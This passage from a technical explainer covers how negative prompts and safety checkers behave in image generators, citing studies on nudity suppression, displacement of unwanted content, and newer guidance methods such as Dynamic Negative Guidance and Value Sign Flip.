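
The last prompt seems the most promising because it answers Ideogram's question about what would be there instead. But it also changes the picture from a guard on duty to something more like a ceremony, which the user may not want. It still includes "soldier", so a holster or a second, armed soldier could appear. Running all four prompts with the same few hundred seeds and counting the guns would show how much each change helps. The plain "soldier guarding a gate" is the essential comparison because it shows how many guns appear when the prompt doesn't mention them.

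Ideogram's advice may matter less for GPT-Image-1.5. When Huang and colleagues added their explicit exclusion to prompts with comparisons, the share of GPT-Image-1.5's pictures that contained the object fell from 57 to 8 percent, while the open models got worse. If a rewritten prompt still produces a rifle, adding "no guns" is worth trying with GPT-Image-1.5, but it could easily make an open model more likely to draw one.

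## Nudity that persists despite exclusion words

A public demo of Anything V3.0, a community model for anime pictures, blocked users' pictures as NSFW even when they typed exclusions into the negative prompt field. In the thread *The NSFW filter is problematic*, MoonlightRose excluded "NSFW" and several words for sexual anatomy, but the demo still blocked a picture of a man in armor. In *fix generating nsfw even when nsfw is in the negative prompts area*, Chocomuku had the same problem when asking for cars and a "G rated person", and got perhaps two pictures through. Neither thread shows a reply from the developer.

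Either the model drew nudity despite the exclusions, or the safety checker blocked harmless pictures. We can't tell which from the posts, because a user whose picture is blocked sees only a replacement image. For the cars, a mistake by the checker seems more likely. But larger experiments show that models still draw some nudity despite exclusion words, and that they can draw far more with a long list covering many kinds of harm than with a short list of sexual terms.

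### Did the model draw nudity?

The safety checker takes only the finished picture as input, not the negative prompt. If it misclassifies a picture, adding exclusions will help only if they happen to change the picture enough to pass.

The checker makes mistakes. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), which tested terms such as "Soccer Ball", the checker blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76 percent of the total, including some for "System Clock". It also let some sexual images through.

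That rate is too low to explain Chocomuku's three blocks in a row. If the demo had blocked 1.76 percent of pictures at random, that would happen about once in 180,000 tries. So something about this demo probably raised the rate. The anime model may draw nudity more often than the original Stable Diffusion, or the checker may wrongly flag anime drawings more often than photographs.

The subjects of the pictures give some indication of whether they contained real nudity. A picture of a car is unlikely to, although an anime model might add a character next to the car. Armor normally covers a man, but the model could have left his chest bare. Fuyuhiko, in *The nsfw filter is annoying*, reports that the demo sometimes blocked pictures even when the prompt box was empty. Without a prompt, the picture depends mostly on the model's training and the starting noise, so real nudity is more plausible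 there than in the car pictures.

To find out whether the blocked pictures show nudity, a developer could save each picture before the checker replaces it and have someone who doesn't know the checker's result label it. If most of the blocked pictures were harmless, the checker would need a different threshold or a replacement. If most showed nudity, the developer could run the same seeds without the exclusion words to see whether the words had helped at all. The developer could also run the checker on a few hundred harmless anime drawings by human artists to see whether it wrongly flags that style.

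A second detector could check large batches of pictures, but it has to be independent of the first. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) warns that using the same detector to steer pictures and to grade them can bias the results. It therefore also used two AI models that can interpret images as graders. One of them, GPT-4o, declined to score some pictures, and the paper counted every refusal as unsafe, which could overstate the amount of nudity.

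### How often nudity appears without exclusions

For ordinary objects and animals, accidental nudity seems to be uncommon. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the safety checker off, to generate images of 100 categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They inspected every category and found nudity in two. "Sarong" produced a few partly nude images, and the problem got worse when they added a dictionary definition that mentions the body. "Ski mask" produced nudity when combined with certain backgrounds. They give no percentages. They call the models "highly susceptible" to producing such content, but two categories out of 100 is fairly weak support for that claim.

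Pictures of people carry more risk. *Safe Latent Diffusion* tested short, neutral prompts that mentioned the body and varied only the country. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries and checked them with NudeNet, a program that detects nudity. On average, 35 percent were explicit nudes, but for one country the figure was over 75 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, where 90 percent of the 100 images closest to that country's prompt showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 percent across the 50 countries.

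More recent models still have the problem. When people rated the pictures in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, about 22 percent of the ratings fell in the NSFW half of a six-point scale. The question also covered sexualized pictures without nudity, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it says that 22 percent of the images contained explicit content. F-Lite's developers say they trained it only on images marked safe for work, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from those of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

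These figures can't be averaged into one base rate because the chance of seeing a nude depends on what the user asks for. Someone who requests full-length pictures of people may see one fairly soon, while someone who requests pictures of soccer balls may never see one.

### The benchmark of 4,703 prompts

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) also introduced the benchmark that most later studies use. The researchers chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they searched Lexica, a website of Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, and collected the prompts behind the 250 closest images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

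A program that scores text for toxicity rated only 1.5 percent of the prompts as toxic, and its scores weakly predicted which prompts would produce inappropriate pictures. Blocking prompts that contain bad words would therefore miss most of the prompts that produce such pictures.

The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. They set NudeNet to detect only exposed genitals, while Q16 is a classifier for a wide range of disturbing content. They compared the 20-term negative prompt described earlier with their own method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which used the same terms.

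SLD keeps the empty text as the reference point and subtracts a separate safety term:

combined = empty + w × (positive − empty − safety)

safety = m × (unsafe − empty)

Here "unsafe" is the prediction made with the 20 terms. The method calculates m separately for each number in the prediction. The value of m is 0 where the positive prediction exceeds the unsafe one by more than a small threshold, and elsewhere it is usually 1, its maximum.

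SLD can leave parts of the prediction unchanged that an ordinary negative prompt would alter. In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.3 for the empty text, 0.2 for the main prompt and 0.5 for the unwanted terms, with a guidance scale of 7.5. With these numbers, m is 1 and SLD gives 0.3 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3 − 0.2), or −1.95, which is similar to the −1.75 from an ordinary negative prompt. If the prediction for the main prompt were 0.6 instead, m would be 0 and SLD would give 2.55, the same as with no exclusion, while an ordinary negative prompt would give 1.25.

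The method has four strengths. The stronger ones start earlier and use a higher threshold, so they change more of the picture.

| Method | Inappropriate images, all categories | Inappropriate images, sexual category |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 39% | 35% |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 18% | 12% |
| SLD, weak | 29% | 23% |
| SLD, medium | 19% | 14% |
| SLD, strong | 13% | 9% |
| SLD, maximum | 9% | 6% |

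The ordinary negative prompt did about as well as medium SLD, but the researchers found that it always changed the picture considerably. It also takes up the negative prompt field, which people need for other things.

Some of the images still flagged as inappropriate were probably harmless. The researchers estimate that the detectors' false alarm rate was roughly equal to the rate of flagged images under maximum SLD, about 6 percent in the sexual category, so about half of the 12 percent left by the negative prompt could be false alarms. The detectors could also have missed some sexual images, because NudeNet was used to detect only genitals. The researchers noticed that medium SLD tended to turn a nude into someone in a bikini, while the stronger settings added more clothing.

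Using a negative prompt clearly worked better than using nothing. That comparison is more useful than the 39 percent figure, which is not a rate for everyday use because of how the researchers chose the prompts.

### Why a negative prompt can still seem useless

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, ran the same benchmark on 11 models, with similar exclusions. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, an ordinary negative prompt reduced the rate in the sexual category from 29 to 9 percent. (The same model started at 35 percent in the earlier study, so small differences in the set-up matter.)

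Even with exclusions, some prompts produce inappropriate images more often than the average suggests. Brack and colleagues estimated that, for the worst of 25 prompts in the sexual category, 87 percent of images would be inappropriate without exclusions and 56 percent with the negative prompt. A user working with such a prompt could reasonably conclude that the exclusions did nothing.

The model also makes a big difference. One version of Stable Diffusion, which its makers had tuned for sexualized pictures, fell from 44 to 22 percent with the negative prompt, nearly the same as Stable Diffusion 2.0 without one (23 percent). If Anything V3.0 has a similar tendency, MoonlightRose's exclusions may have worked and still left plenty of nudity, but nobody seems to have run this benchmark on that model.

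A better text encoder may help. MultiFusion combines the image network from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a more capable encoder, and its nudity rate fell from 22 to 2 percent with exclusion words. Brack and colleagues think the encoder better captures the meaning of those words.

### Newer figures

Recent studies often count exposed body parts rather than inappropriate images, so their numbers can't be compared directly with those from 2023. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts, and between 15 and 23 for recent safety methods.

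*ScaleErasure* (2026) used the same prompts with a newer kind of generator, which builds a picture from coarse to fine. The generator produced 1,042 detections on its own, 744 with medium SLD, 474 with strong SLD and 182 with the paper's own method. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary negative prompt.

These totals are an imperfect measure of nudity, because 485 of the original 1,042 detections were armpits. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 283 to 132 with strong SLD, but detections of genitals rose from 3 to 8, which is too few to mean much. UCE, a method that edits the model itself, cut the total to 646, mainly by removing armpits, while detections of breasts rose to 303 and genitals to 22. A method can therefore lower the total while producing more of what most people would call nudity.

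The detector adds further uncertainty. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts. For that reason, the paper treats small differences between methods as insignificant. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raised NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, whereas *SafeDiffusion-R1* used 0.6.

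The November 2026 paper also reports Q16 checks of pictures from 60 especially risky prompts in each of six categories other than sexual content. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images for 53 to 87 percent of the prompts, depending on the category. With a recent combination of safeguards, the range was 23 to 37 percent. Because these were the worst prompts, the results reflect everyday use even less than those from the full benchmark.

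Much of the newest work on nudity uses prompts that attackers designed to get around safeguards. Choi and colleagues, for example, tested their 2026 guidance method on four collections of such prompts. This is a reasonable way to test a defense, but the results are little help in estimating how often a request for a car produces a nude image.

### Less nudity, more disturbing pictures

Suppressing nudity can make other unwanted content more common. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. Its method predicts the finished picture at each denoising step, uses CLIP to compare it with unwanted concepts, and steers the picture away if the match is too close. A separate model guides this correction, so the method isn't a negative prompt.

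They tested three versions on benchmark prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing, with about 16,000 images per version. The first used the single phrase "violence and nudity", the second used the sexual concepts from Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and the third used "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" and "harmful" as four separate concepts.

| Version | Nudity (NudeNet) | Disturbing content (Q16) | Visual appeal score |
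|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.9% | 30.8% | 5.09 |
| "Violence and nudity" | 8.5% | 26.6% | 4.75 |
| Sexual concepts only | 6.6% | 35.9% | 4.70 |
| Four separate concepts | 5.3% | 27.9% | 4.69 |

In an example of displacement, the version with only sexual concepts more than halved nudity, but the share of disturbing images rose by about five percentage points, or roughly 800 more images in 16,000.

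Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the correction may have lowered the quality of the pictures, which could make disturbing content more likely when the concepts cover only sex. Lower quality alone can't explain the disturbing content, because the version with four concepts had slightly less appealing pictures than the uncorrected model but fewer disturbing ones. Both of the other versions also pushed against violence. Perhaps using only sexual concepts moved pictures away from nudity without stopping them from becoming violent or grotesque.

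Q16 could also be flagging distorted bodies rather than violence. Testing this would require comparing pairs of images from the same seed, with and without the correction, and recording what replaced the nudity. The case for displacement would be much stronger if the replacements were mostly blood and injuries than if they were mostly badly drawn limbs.

### When the list covers too much

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, found that a negative prompt naming every kind of harm, which might seem a good way to avoid displacement, can be much worse at preventing nudity than a narrower one. They applied SLD's maximum setting to 500 sexual prompts and changed only the excluded terms. The percentages below are the shares of images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts.

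| Excluded terms | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 50.2% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 40.4% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 18.2% |

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, excluding only hate slightly increased nudity. This could be another case of displacement, but the evidence is weaker because the increase was 26 images in 500, did not occur with Stable Diffusion 3, and almost disappeared with a more detailed list of hateful terms.

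The evidence that a broad list weakens exclusion is much more convincing. The effect appeared in both models, with three different sets of terms, and with a safety method that changes the text encoding instead of the noise prediction. It also appeared on 500 violent prompts, where excluding only violent terms reduced inappropriate images from 52.8 to 6.2 percent, while excluding the full list reduced them only to 13.6 percent.

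Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the different terms pushing in different directions. The push away from sexual content, for example, is sometimes nearly opposite to the push away from theft. When the model combines all the terms into one prediction, these pushes partly cancel out. The researchers' own method therefore picks one category at each step.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 study, where maximum SLD with the same 20 terms left only 6 percent of images in the sexual category inappropriate. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The 2023 prompts came from a search for similar images and were often mild, while Xiang and colleagues chose prompts specifically for their sexual content. They also counted more kinds of exposed body parts. A broad list may be enough for a prompt that only occasionally leads to nudity, but not for one that strongly calls for it.

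Xiang and colleagues didn't test ordinary negative prompts, but a similar effect is likely because the model also makes a single prediction from the whole list. The InstantID developers added ten nudity terms to a list about cats, drones and guns, and those terms might have worked better alone. But this probably doesn't explain MoonlightRose's problem, since the terms in that post were all sexual.

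### Exclusion words or a separate filter?

In the discussion *NSFW*, a user asked for a safety filter in FABRIC, a research demo that adapts pictures to a user's feedback. The developer replied that FABRIC had no such filter and that adding "nsfw" to the negative prompt should help. Later, the developer was open to an optional filter and suggested Stable Diffusion's safety checker as a starting point. Another user objected that overly sensitive filters make experimental tools unusable, citing an image editor that refused to draw an explosion.

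obtion, in *Can I input a negative prompt*, asked the same kind of question about the model Playground v2.5. The reply, which may not have come from a developer, was that a negative prompt helps a lot but isn't completely reliable, and that a normal NSFW filter is usually better.

The FABRIC developer's advice was reasonable but limited. Negative prompts reduced inappropriate sexual images by half or more in most of the models Brack and colleagues tested. But those tests used a list of terms, so they don't show how well "nsfw" works alone. The word's effect probably depends on whether it appeared in the model's training captions. Choi and colleagues used seven sexual terms as their negative prompt for nudity, which fits the evidence for a short, specific list.

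The Playground reply is right that a filter, unlike a negative prompt, can stop a nude picture after the model has drawn it. How well this works depends on the filter. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught only 40 percent of the images that people had marked unsafe. Many of the unsafe images were violent or otherwise harmful without being sexual, so the checker is probably better at catching nudity than this figure suggests.

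Using both a negative prompt and a filter makes the most sense when nudity would be a serious problem. Suppose 29 out of 100 pictures would show nudity, a negative prompt reduces this to 9, and a filter catches nine out of ten nude pictures. The filter alone would let about three through, and adding the negative prompt would reduce that to about one. Users would also have fewer pictures blocked. *Safe Latent Diffusion* likewise recommends adding a safety checker to its strongest setting for sensitive uses, such as tools for children.

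The Anything V3.0 demo already had both a safety checker and a list of exclusion words, and its users were still unhappy. If the checker was blocking harmless images of cars, the developer needed to fix the checker. If the model was drawing nudity despite the exclusion words, a different model would probably have helped more than a longer list.

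## How image services read, screen or drop exclusion words

Stable Diffusion's safety checker examines only the finished picture. Midjourney also screens the words in the prompt, including those the user wants to exclude, which can make an ordinary request about clothes look like a request for nudity. Several other makers have dropped the negative prompt field from their newer models, and many fast models ignore negative prompts.

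### Midjourney's "--no modern clothing"

Midjourney users exclude things by adding "--no" and a list to the end of the prompt. *No*, Midjourney's manual page for this feature, warns against writing "--no modern clothing" because the moderation system reads each word after "--no" separately, as "no modern" and "no clothing". The second part looks like a request for someone without clothes and can trigger a warning.

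Midjourney documents a warning in this case, but no nude image. The moderation system checks the text, so a warning doesn't show what the image model drew or would have drawn. Midjourney doesn't suggest that the image model also splits the phrase in two.

The phrase could still push a picture toward bare skin for a different reason. According to Midjourney, "--no" equals a weight of −0.5, so "portrait of a farmer --no modern clothing" should be equivalent to "portrait of a farmer:: modern clothing::-0.5". Nearly all pictures that match "modern clothing" contain clothes. Steering away from them might put the farmer in a tunic, or it might leave the farmer wearing less, which would be displacement. Nobody seems to have counted how often either happens.

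It is also unclear how strong a weight of −0.5 is, because Midjourney doesn't publish its formula. The rule that the weights must add up to more than zero offers a clue. A formula that divides each weight by the total would need such a rule:

- Weights of 1 and −0.5 add up to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives 2 and −1, the same multipliers as an ordinary negative prompt at a guidance scale of 2.
- Weights of 1 and −2, which Midjourney gives as an example of an error, add up to −1. Dividing by −1 gives −1 and 2, so the model would avoid the main subject and draw the excluded one.

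If this guess is right, "--no" has a fairly weak effect, unless Midjourney amplifies it afterward. That would fit an older version of Midjourney's *No*, in which adding "--no fruit" to a still life reduced the amount of fruit but didn't remove it all.

Midjourney recommends leaving out "--no" and naming the clothes the person should wear, for example "a farmer in a linen tunic and a wool cloak". The prompt then contains no "no clothing" instruction for the moderation system to flag, and nothing steers the image model away from clothes. Writing "without modern clothing" in the main prompt would be a worse fix, because the model could easily pick up the words "modern clothing" and produce jeans.

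Midjourney still supports "--no". Its *Version* page lists the feature for V6, V7 and V8.1, and Crosley's *AI Image Generation* adds V8.2. But weighted prompts stopped working after version 6.1, so users of newer models can't adjust how strong an exclusion is, or easily check that "--no" still equals a weight of −0.5.

MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023) found that Midjourney refused prompts containing "placenta", "cervix" or "fallopian tubes", and sometimes blocked the users who tried them. Midjourney called the ban a temporary measure against shocking or gory images. If the ban also covered words after "--no", Midjourney would have refused prompts from users who listed these terms there to avoid nudity, but the article doesn't report a case like this.

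### Fields that makers keep, limit or drop

Unity, which makes software for building games, has kept its negative prompt field even though it doesn't always work. In the bug report *Negative Prompt does not exclude features from generated images*, the prompt was "Cat", the negative prompt was "Ears", and the generated cats had ears. Unity closed the report as "By Design" and gave no reason.

One possible reason is that the models behind the field are very different. Unity's *Prompt guidelines for asset generation* names Flux 1, Stable Diffusion XL and GPT Image 1 as examples of its base models. Stable Diffusion XL normally uses the guidance rule, but the main open versions of Flux 1 don't support negative prompts. The bug report doesn't name the model, so this is a guess.

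It may also just be hard to generate a cat without ears. *VSF* tested 200 pairs of prompts in which the negative prompt usually named an essential part of the subject, such as the wheels of a bike. Even in slower models that support ordinary guidance, negative prompts scored only 0.300 for keeping that part out of the image.

Unity still offers a negative prompt field. Its 2026 manual page, *Remove unwanted elements with negative prompts*, says that negative prompts work across all its generators, including the one for sound, but that results vary significantly by model. The page recommends excluding "distorted anatomy" and "low resolution" to address common quality problems. Users who follow this advice may therefore be entering stock terms in a field their model ignores.

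Recraft, a design tool, has been more open about the limits of negative prompts. In *Negative prompts not working*, a feedback thread that is still open, Beryl Narwhal complained of not being able to get a picture of a bottle without a dropper on top. Other users reported unwanted borders and badly drawn fingers. Someone who appears to be on Recraft's staff replied that negative prompts "may not always work as expected" and suggested rephrasing them.

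Recraft's developer documentation, *Endpoints*, limits negative prompts for new images to the V2 and V3 models, but the default is the newer V4.1. A developer who copies an old request but leaves out the model name could lose the exclusions. The documentation doesn't specify whether the service would reject such a request or ignore the negative prompt.

The public demo of CogVideoX, a video generator, has no negative prompt field. A user who kept getting "weird results" asked for one in the thread *negative prompt*, and a developer replied that the team had not trained the model on negative prompts. As with the similar claim about Stable Diffusion 3, this can't be the whole reason, and Hao and colleagues used negative prompts with CogVideoX-5B. The developers could probably have added a field, though they may have been right to expect unreliable results. The thread shows no later change.

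Google offered negative prompts for some versions of Imagen. To keep people out of an image of a street, Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* recommends entering "people" as a negative prompt instead of asking for a street "with no people". That advice is now largely out of date. According to Firebase's *ImagenGenerationConfig interface*, a reference page for Google's app-building service, one of the two routes to Imagen stopped supporting negative prompts after imagen-3.0-generate-002. Google Cloud's *Imagen 3* gives that version a discontinuation date of June 30, 2026.

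In a code comment, Firebase tells developers to move to Google's Gemini image models, also known as Nano Banana, because all Imagen models are being retired. Google recommends "semantic negative prompts" for the Gemini models, according to the help pages of Nightjar, an image software company. Despite the name, these are positive descriptions like the ones Ideogram recommends.

Ideogram and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, have moved in the same direction. The table compares four makers' documentation for their own models.

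| Maker | Models with a negative prompt field | Newer models without one |
|---|---|---|
| Recraft | V2, V3 | V4, V4.1 |
| Ideogram | 3.0 | 4.0, 4.5 |
| Google, through its Gemini Developer API | Imagen, up to imagen-3.0-generate-002 | Later Imagen versions |
| Black Forest Labs | None listed | FLUX.2, FLUX 3 Image |

Where Ideogram still has a negative prompt field, it warns that a classical guitar may keep its strings even if the user excludes them, because the main prompt includes a guitar. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* recommends positive descriptions, such as "empty street, deserted scene" instead of "no people".

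Black Forest Labs says "Remove the cat from the sofa" does work as an instruction to FLUX 3 Image when the user is editing a picture that has a cat in it. Someone who gets an unwanted gun in an otherwise good picture might therefore do better to edit out the gun than to generate a new picture with an exclusion, although the company gives no success rates.

### Why fast models ignore the field

With fast models, the negative prompt field often accepts text but has no effect. This is more misleading than having no field at all, because a missing field is easy to notice.

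Ordinary guidance is slow because the network makes two predictions at every step. Developers can avoid this delay through distillation, training a new model to imitate the slower one's results. The new model can skip the second prediction, take fewer steps, or both.

To remove the second prediction, developers train the new model to produce in a single prediction what the old model produced after guidance. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) explains that the guidance scale then becomes an extra input to the network. The user can still change the scale, but the program no longer subtracts one prediction from another. If the old model used the empty text as its reference point, as is usual, the new model has learned to imitate a push away from the empty text, but not from "gun" or "nudity".

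The open model FLUX.1-dev uses "distilled guidance", which does not support negative prompts, according to a reply to stduhpf in *Confused about the need for CFG*. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) ran the model with 25 steps in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, so a high step count doesn't mean that the negative prompt works.

The guidance scale can also be misleading. Hugging Face's *Flux2*, the software documentation for FLUX.2, lists a default scale of 4 for the main model. In ordinary guidance, a scale of 4 would multiply the negative prediction by 3, but the main model only takes the number as an input to its network, and its program has no setting for a negative prompt. A smaller model in the same family, FLUX.2 klein base, does use ordinary guidance. Its program accepts a negative prompt only if the developer has already converted it from text into numbers.

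Models that generate images in fewer steps often need the guidance scale fixed at 1, where the negative prompt cancels out of the formula. Krea 2 Turbo is a recent example. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI-Krea2-NAG* (2026) reports that users could steer it only through the main prompt until someone released an add-on that excludes things in another way. Stability AI says in its documentation that SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, doesn't use negative prompts.

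Versions of the same model can differ in whether they accept a negative prompt. AWS's *Stability.ai Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* lists a negative prompt of up to 10,000 characters for the full model. Zenlayer, which resells access to Stability AI's models, includes the field in its request format but notes that Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo doesn't support it. Someone who switches to a faster version can therefore lose every exclusion, even if they keep the same prompts.

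### Changing the guidance scale

Raising the guidance scale on a fast model usually doesn't restore the negative prompt's effect. In a slow model, each step changes the picture only a little, so the positive and negative predictions still lead to similar pictures. Chen and colleagues explain that in a model with very few steps, the two predictions lead to very different finished pictures after a single step. Subtracting one from the other then produces severe flaws instead of removing an object.

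*VSF* shows an example from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, run with four steps and a guidance scale of 2.8. The main prompt described a Canadian winter landscape and the negative prompt included "lake", but the lake stayed and the trees came out in garish colors. With even fewer steps, the picture can look like a blend of both prompts, so a negative prompt that names a gun might add one, though the paper's example doesn't involve weapons.

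There are exceptions. *FastFace* (2025), a study of generating a particular person's face with fast models, found that one of them, LCM, tolerated scales between 1 and 2, a range that includes the default of 1.5 in InstantID's fast mode. But even at 2, the formula multiplies the negative prediction by only 1, compared with 6.5 at the common scale of 7.5, so the exclusion is probably much weaker.

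Scales below 1 are potentially worse, because the formula then adds the negative prompt instead of subtracting it. xxiiyu explains this in a guide to ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models. With the earlier example values of 0.2 for the main prompt and 0.5 for the negative prompt, the results are:

| Guidance scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 + 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) | −0.1, away from the negative prompt |
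| 1 | 0.5 + 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) | 0.2, the main prompt alone |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) | 0.35, halfway between the two |
| 0 | 0.5 + 0 × (0.2 − 0.5) | 0.5, the negative prompt alone |

This could cause problems for users who move settings between programs. Stability AI tells users of Hugging Face's software to set the scale for SDXL-Turbo to 0, which turns guidance off and leaves only the main prompt. In a program that applies the formula literally, 0 would leave only the negative prompt. If that prompt were a copied list of words for nudity and weapons, the model would generate an image from those words. No one seems to have reported such a case, but it follows from the formula, and a user who ran into it would probably think the model had done the opposite of what they asked.

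### What a copied safety list does on these models

At a guidance scale of exactly 1, a copied list of nudity or weapon terms gives no protection. The user may not notice, because the picture looks normal and the words are still in the negative prompt box. A service that relies on such a list needs another safeguard when it switches to a fast model. Google Cloud, for example, describes a separate safety filter for Imagen, with scores for categories that include "Porn" and "Firearms & Weapons".

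If someone using Krea 2 Turbo at a scale of 1 excludes "gun" and gets a gun anyway, the negative prompt didn't cause it. The main prompt or the model probably did, unless the service also copies the excluded words into the main prompt.

A user can check whether a negative prompt field does anything by generating a picture twice with the same seed, once with the field empty and once with a word that should obviously change the picture, such as its main color. If the two pictures are identical, the field almost certainly has no effect. If they differ, the user should first run an unchanged prompt twice to check that the same seed gives the same picture. Ideogram doesn't guarantee identical pictures from the same seed, and Midjourney describes those from V8.1 as 99 percent identical, so a small difference on these services may have nothing to do with the negative prompt.

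## Guidance methods meant to replace plain subtraction

The ordinary guidance rule does nothing in many fast models. In slower ones, it pushes away from the excluded thing with the same strength at every step, whether or not that thing is forming. Of the proposed replacements, four methods from 2025 and 2026 cover the main ideas. Three vary the strength of the push from step to step. The fourth, Value Sign Flip, moves the exclusion inside the network so that it works in fast models.

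The results are promising, especially for nudity, but they leave the main questions about copied lists unanswered. None of the tests counted guns or checked whether excluding something had caused it to appear.

### One step by hand

Suppose the main prompt describes a portrait, the negative prompt is "gun", and the picture never contained a gun. As in the earlier examples, the positive prediction is 0.2, the negative one is 0.5 and the guidance scale w is 7.5. The guidance rule can be rearranged to separate out the push:

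combined = positive − (w − 1) × (negative − positive)

The push is 6.5 × 0.3, or 1.95, which moves the result from 0.2 to −1.75. The rule produces this large change even though there is no gun to remove.

Suppose the program estimates a probability of only 0.02 that a gun is forming. Multiplying the push by 0.02 shrinks it to 0.039, and the result is 0.161, close to the original 0.2. Dynamic Negative Guidance uses a slightly different factor, p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability.

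| Case | Factor | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push | 1 | 1.95 | −1.75 |
| p = 0.02 | 0.0204 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 1.95 | −1.75 |
| p = 0.9 | 9 | 17.55 | −17.35 |

Programs cap the probability because, near 1, a small error in the estimate changes the push enormously, as the last row shows. The table also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it uses a base strength of 6.5, and the method's developers usually set the base strength about ten times higher than for an ordinary negative prompt. With a base strength of 65, a probability of 0.02 gives a push of 0.40, still only about a fifth of the constant push.

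Scaling the push requires three predictions per step instead of two. In the ordinary rule, the same subtraction both removes the gun and makes the picture match the main prompt more closely. Turning it down weakens both effects, so the program needs a separate prediction from the empty text to keep the picture on topic.

### Dynamic Negative Guidance

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, estimates the probability from predictions that the network makes anyway. At each step, the main prompt and the excluded text each imply a slightly different next picture. The program measures how far the actual next picture is from each of them and updates the probability:

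new p = old p × exp((τ × (distance to main − distance to excluded) + δ) / 2σ²)

The distances are squared, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the step. If the picture lands closer to what the excluded text implies, p rises. The setting τ, usually around 0.2, damps random fluctuations. The small bonus δ is added because p tends to fall much faster than it rises. This happens because the prediction for a gun can be badly wrong when the picture doesn't contain one, while the main prompt's prediction is rarely far off.

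In the tests with Stable Diffusion 2, p started at 0.01. For images of a medieval feast, the base strength was 27, so the multiplier on the push started at about 0.27. The ordinary negative prompt in the same comparison used a multiplier of 3.4 throughout.

Most of the evidence comes from much simpler models that generate handwritten digits or small pictures of things like airplanes and cats. The researchers removed four categories from each model, one at a time. In every case, among settings that almost eliminated the category, the dynamic method gave better pictures and a more even mix of the remaining categories than either a constant push or Safe Latent Diffusion.

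The Stable Diffusion test used only five main prompts, each with a related and an unrelated negative prompt. For the feast, these were "Chalices, candles" and "Kids playing football". A good method should change the picture when given the related negative prompt and leave it unchanged when given the unrelated one. The researchers measured how similar each picture was to the original, then subtracted the similarity for the related prompt from the similarity for the unrelated one.

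The average difference was 0.052 for the dynamic method and 0.007 for ordinary negative prompts, so with ordinary negative prompts an irrelevant exclusion changed the picture almost as much as a relevant one. For the feast, the irrelevant exclusion "Kids playing football" changed the picture more than the relevant one did. It removed all the people from the hall, probably because of the word "kids". This is some of the best evidence that irrelevant words in a copied list, like the cats and drones in InstantID's, can alter a picture.

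The researchers didn't check whether the excluded objects were gone, and they tuned the settings separately for each prompt. Choi and colleagues later partly addressed this by testing their own version of the method on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. At a low value of τ, the probability stayed so small that the guidance away from nudity had almost no effect. They attribute this to "not nude" covering every other kind of picture, whereas "not an airplane" in the simpler test meant one of nine known categories.

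Raising τ to 1.5 made the method work better than an ordinary negative prompt on two of the three main sets of prompts and equally well on the third, but it also made some harmless pictures blurry or garish. On a standard measure of distance from the original model's pictures, where lower is better, it scored 56.0, against 51.7 for an ordinary negative prompt, even though the method is supposed to stay closer to the original pictures. The score was still about 53 at the low setting, where the push should have left the pictures almost unchanged, so some other difference in the set-up may be partly responsible.

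### Value Sign Flip

Fast models need a different approach, because subtracting whole predictions spoils their pictures. *VSF*, presented at ICLR in 2026, works in the attention layers, where the network matches regions of the picture to words. Each word has a key, which determines how strongly a region matches it, and a value, which is what the word contributes to that region. Value Sign Flip puts the words of both prompts into the same attention calculation but reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

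output = softmax(Q × [K₊, K₋] / √d) × [V₊, −αV₋]

Q represents the regions of the picture, K the keys and V the values. Plus and minus signs mark the keys and values from the positive and negative prompts. The softmax turns the matches between Q and K into shares that add up to 1, d is the length of each key, and α sets the strength of the exclusion.

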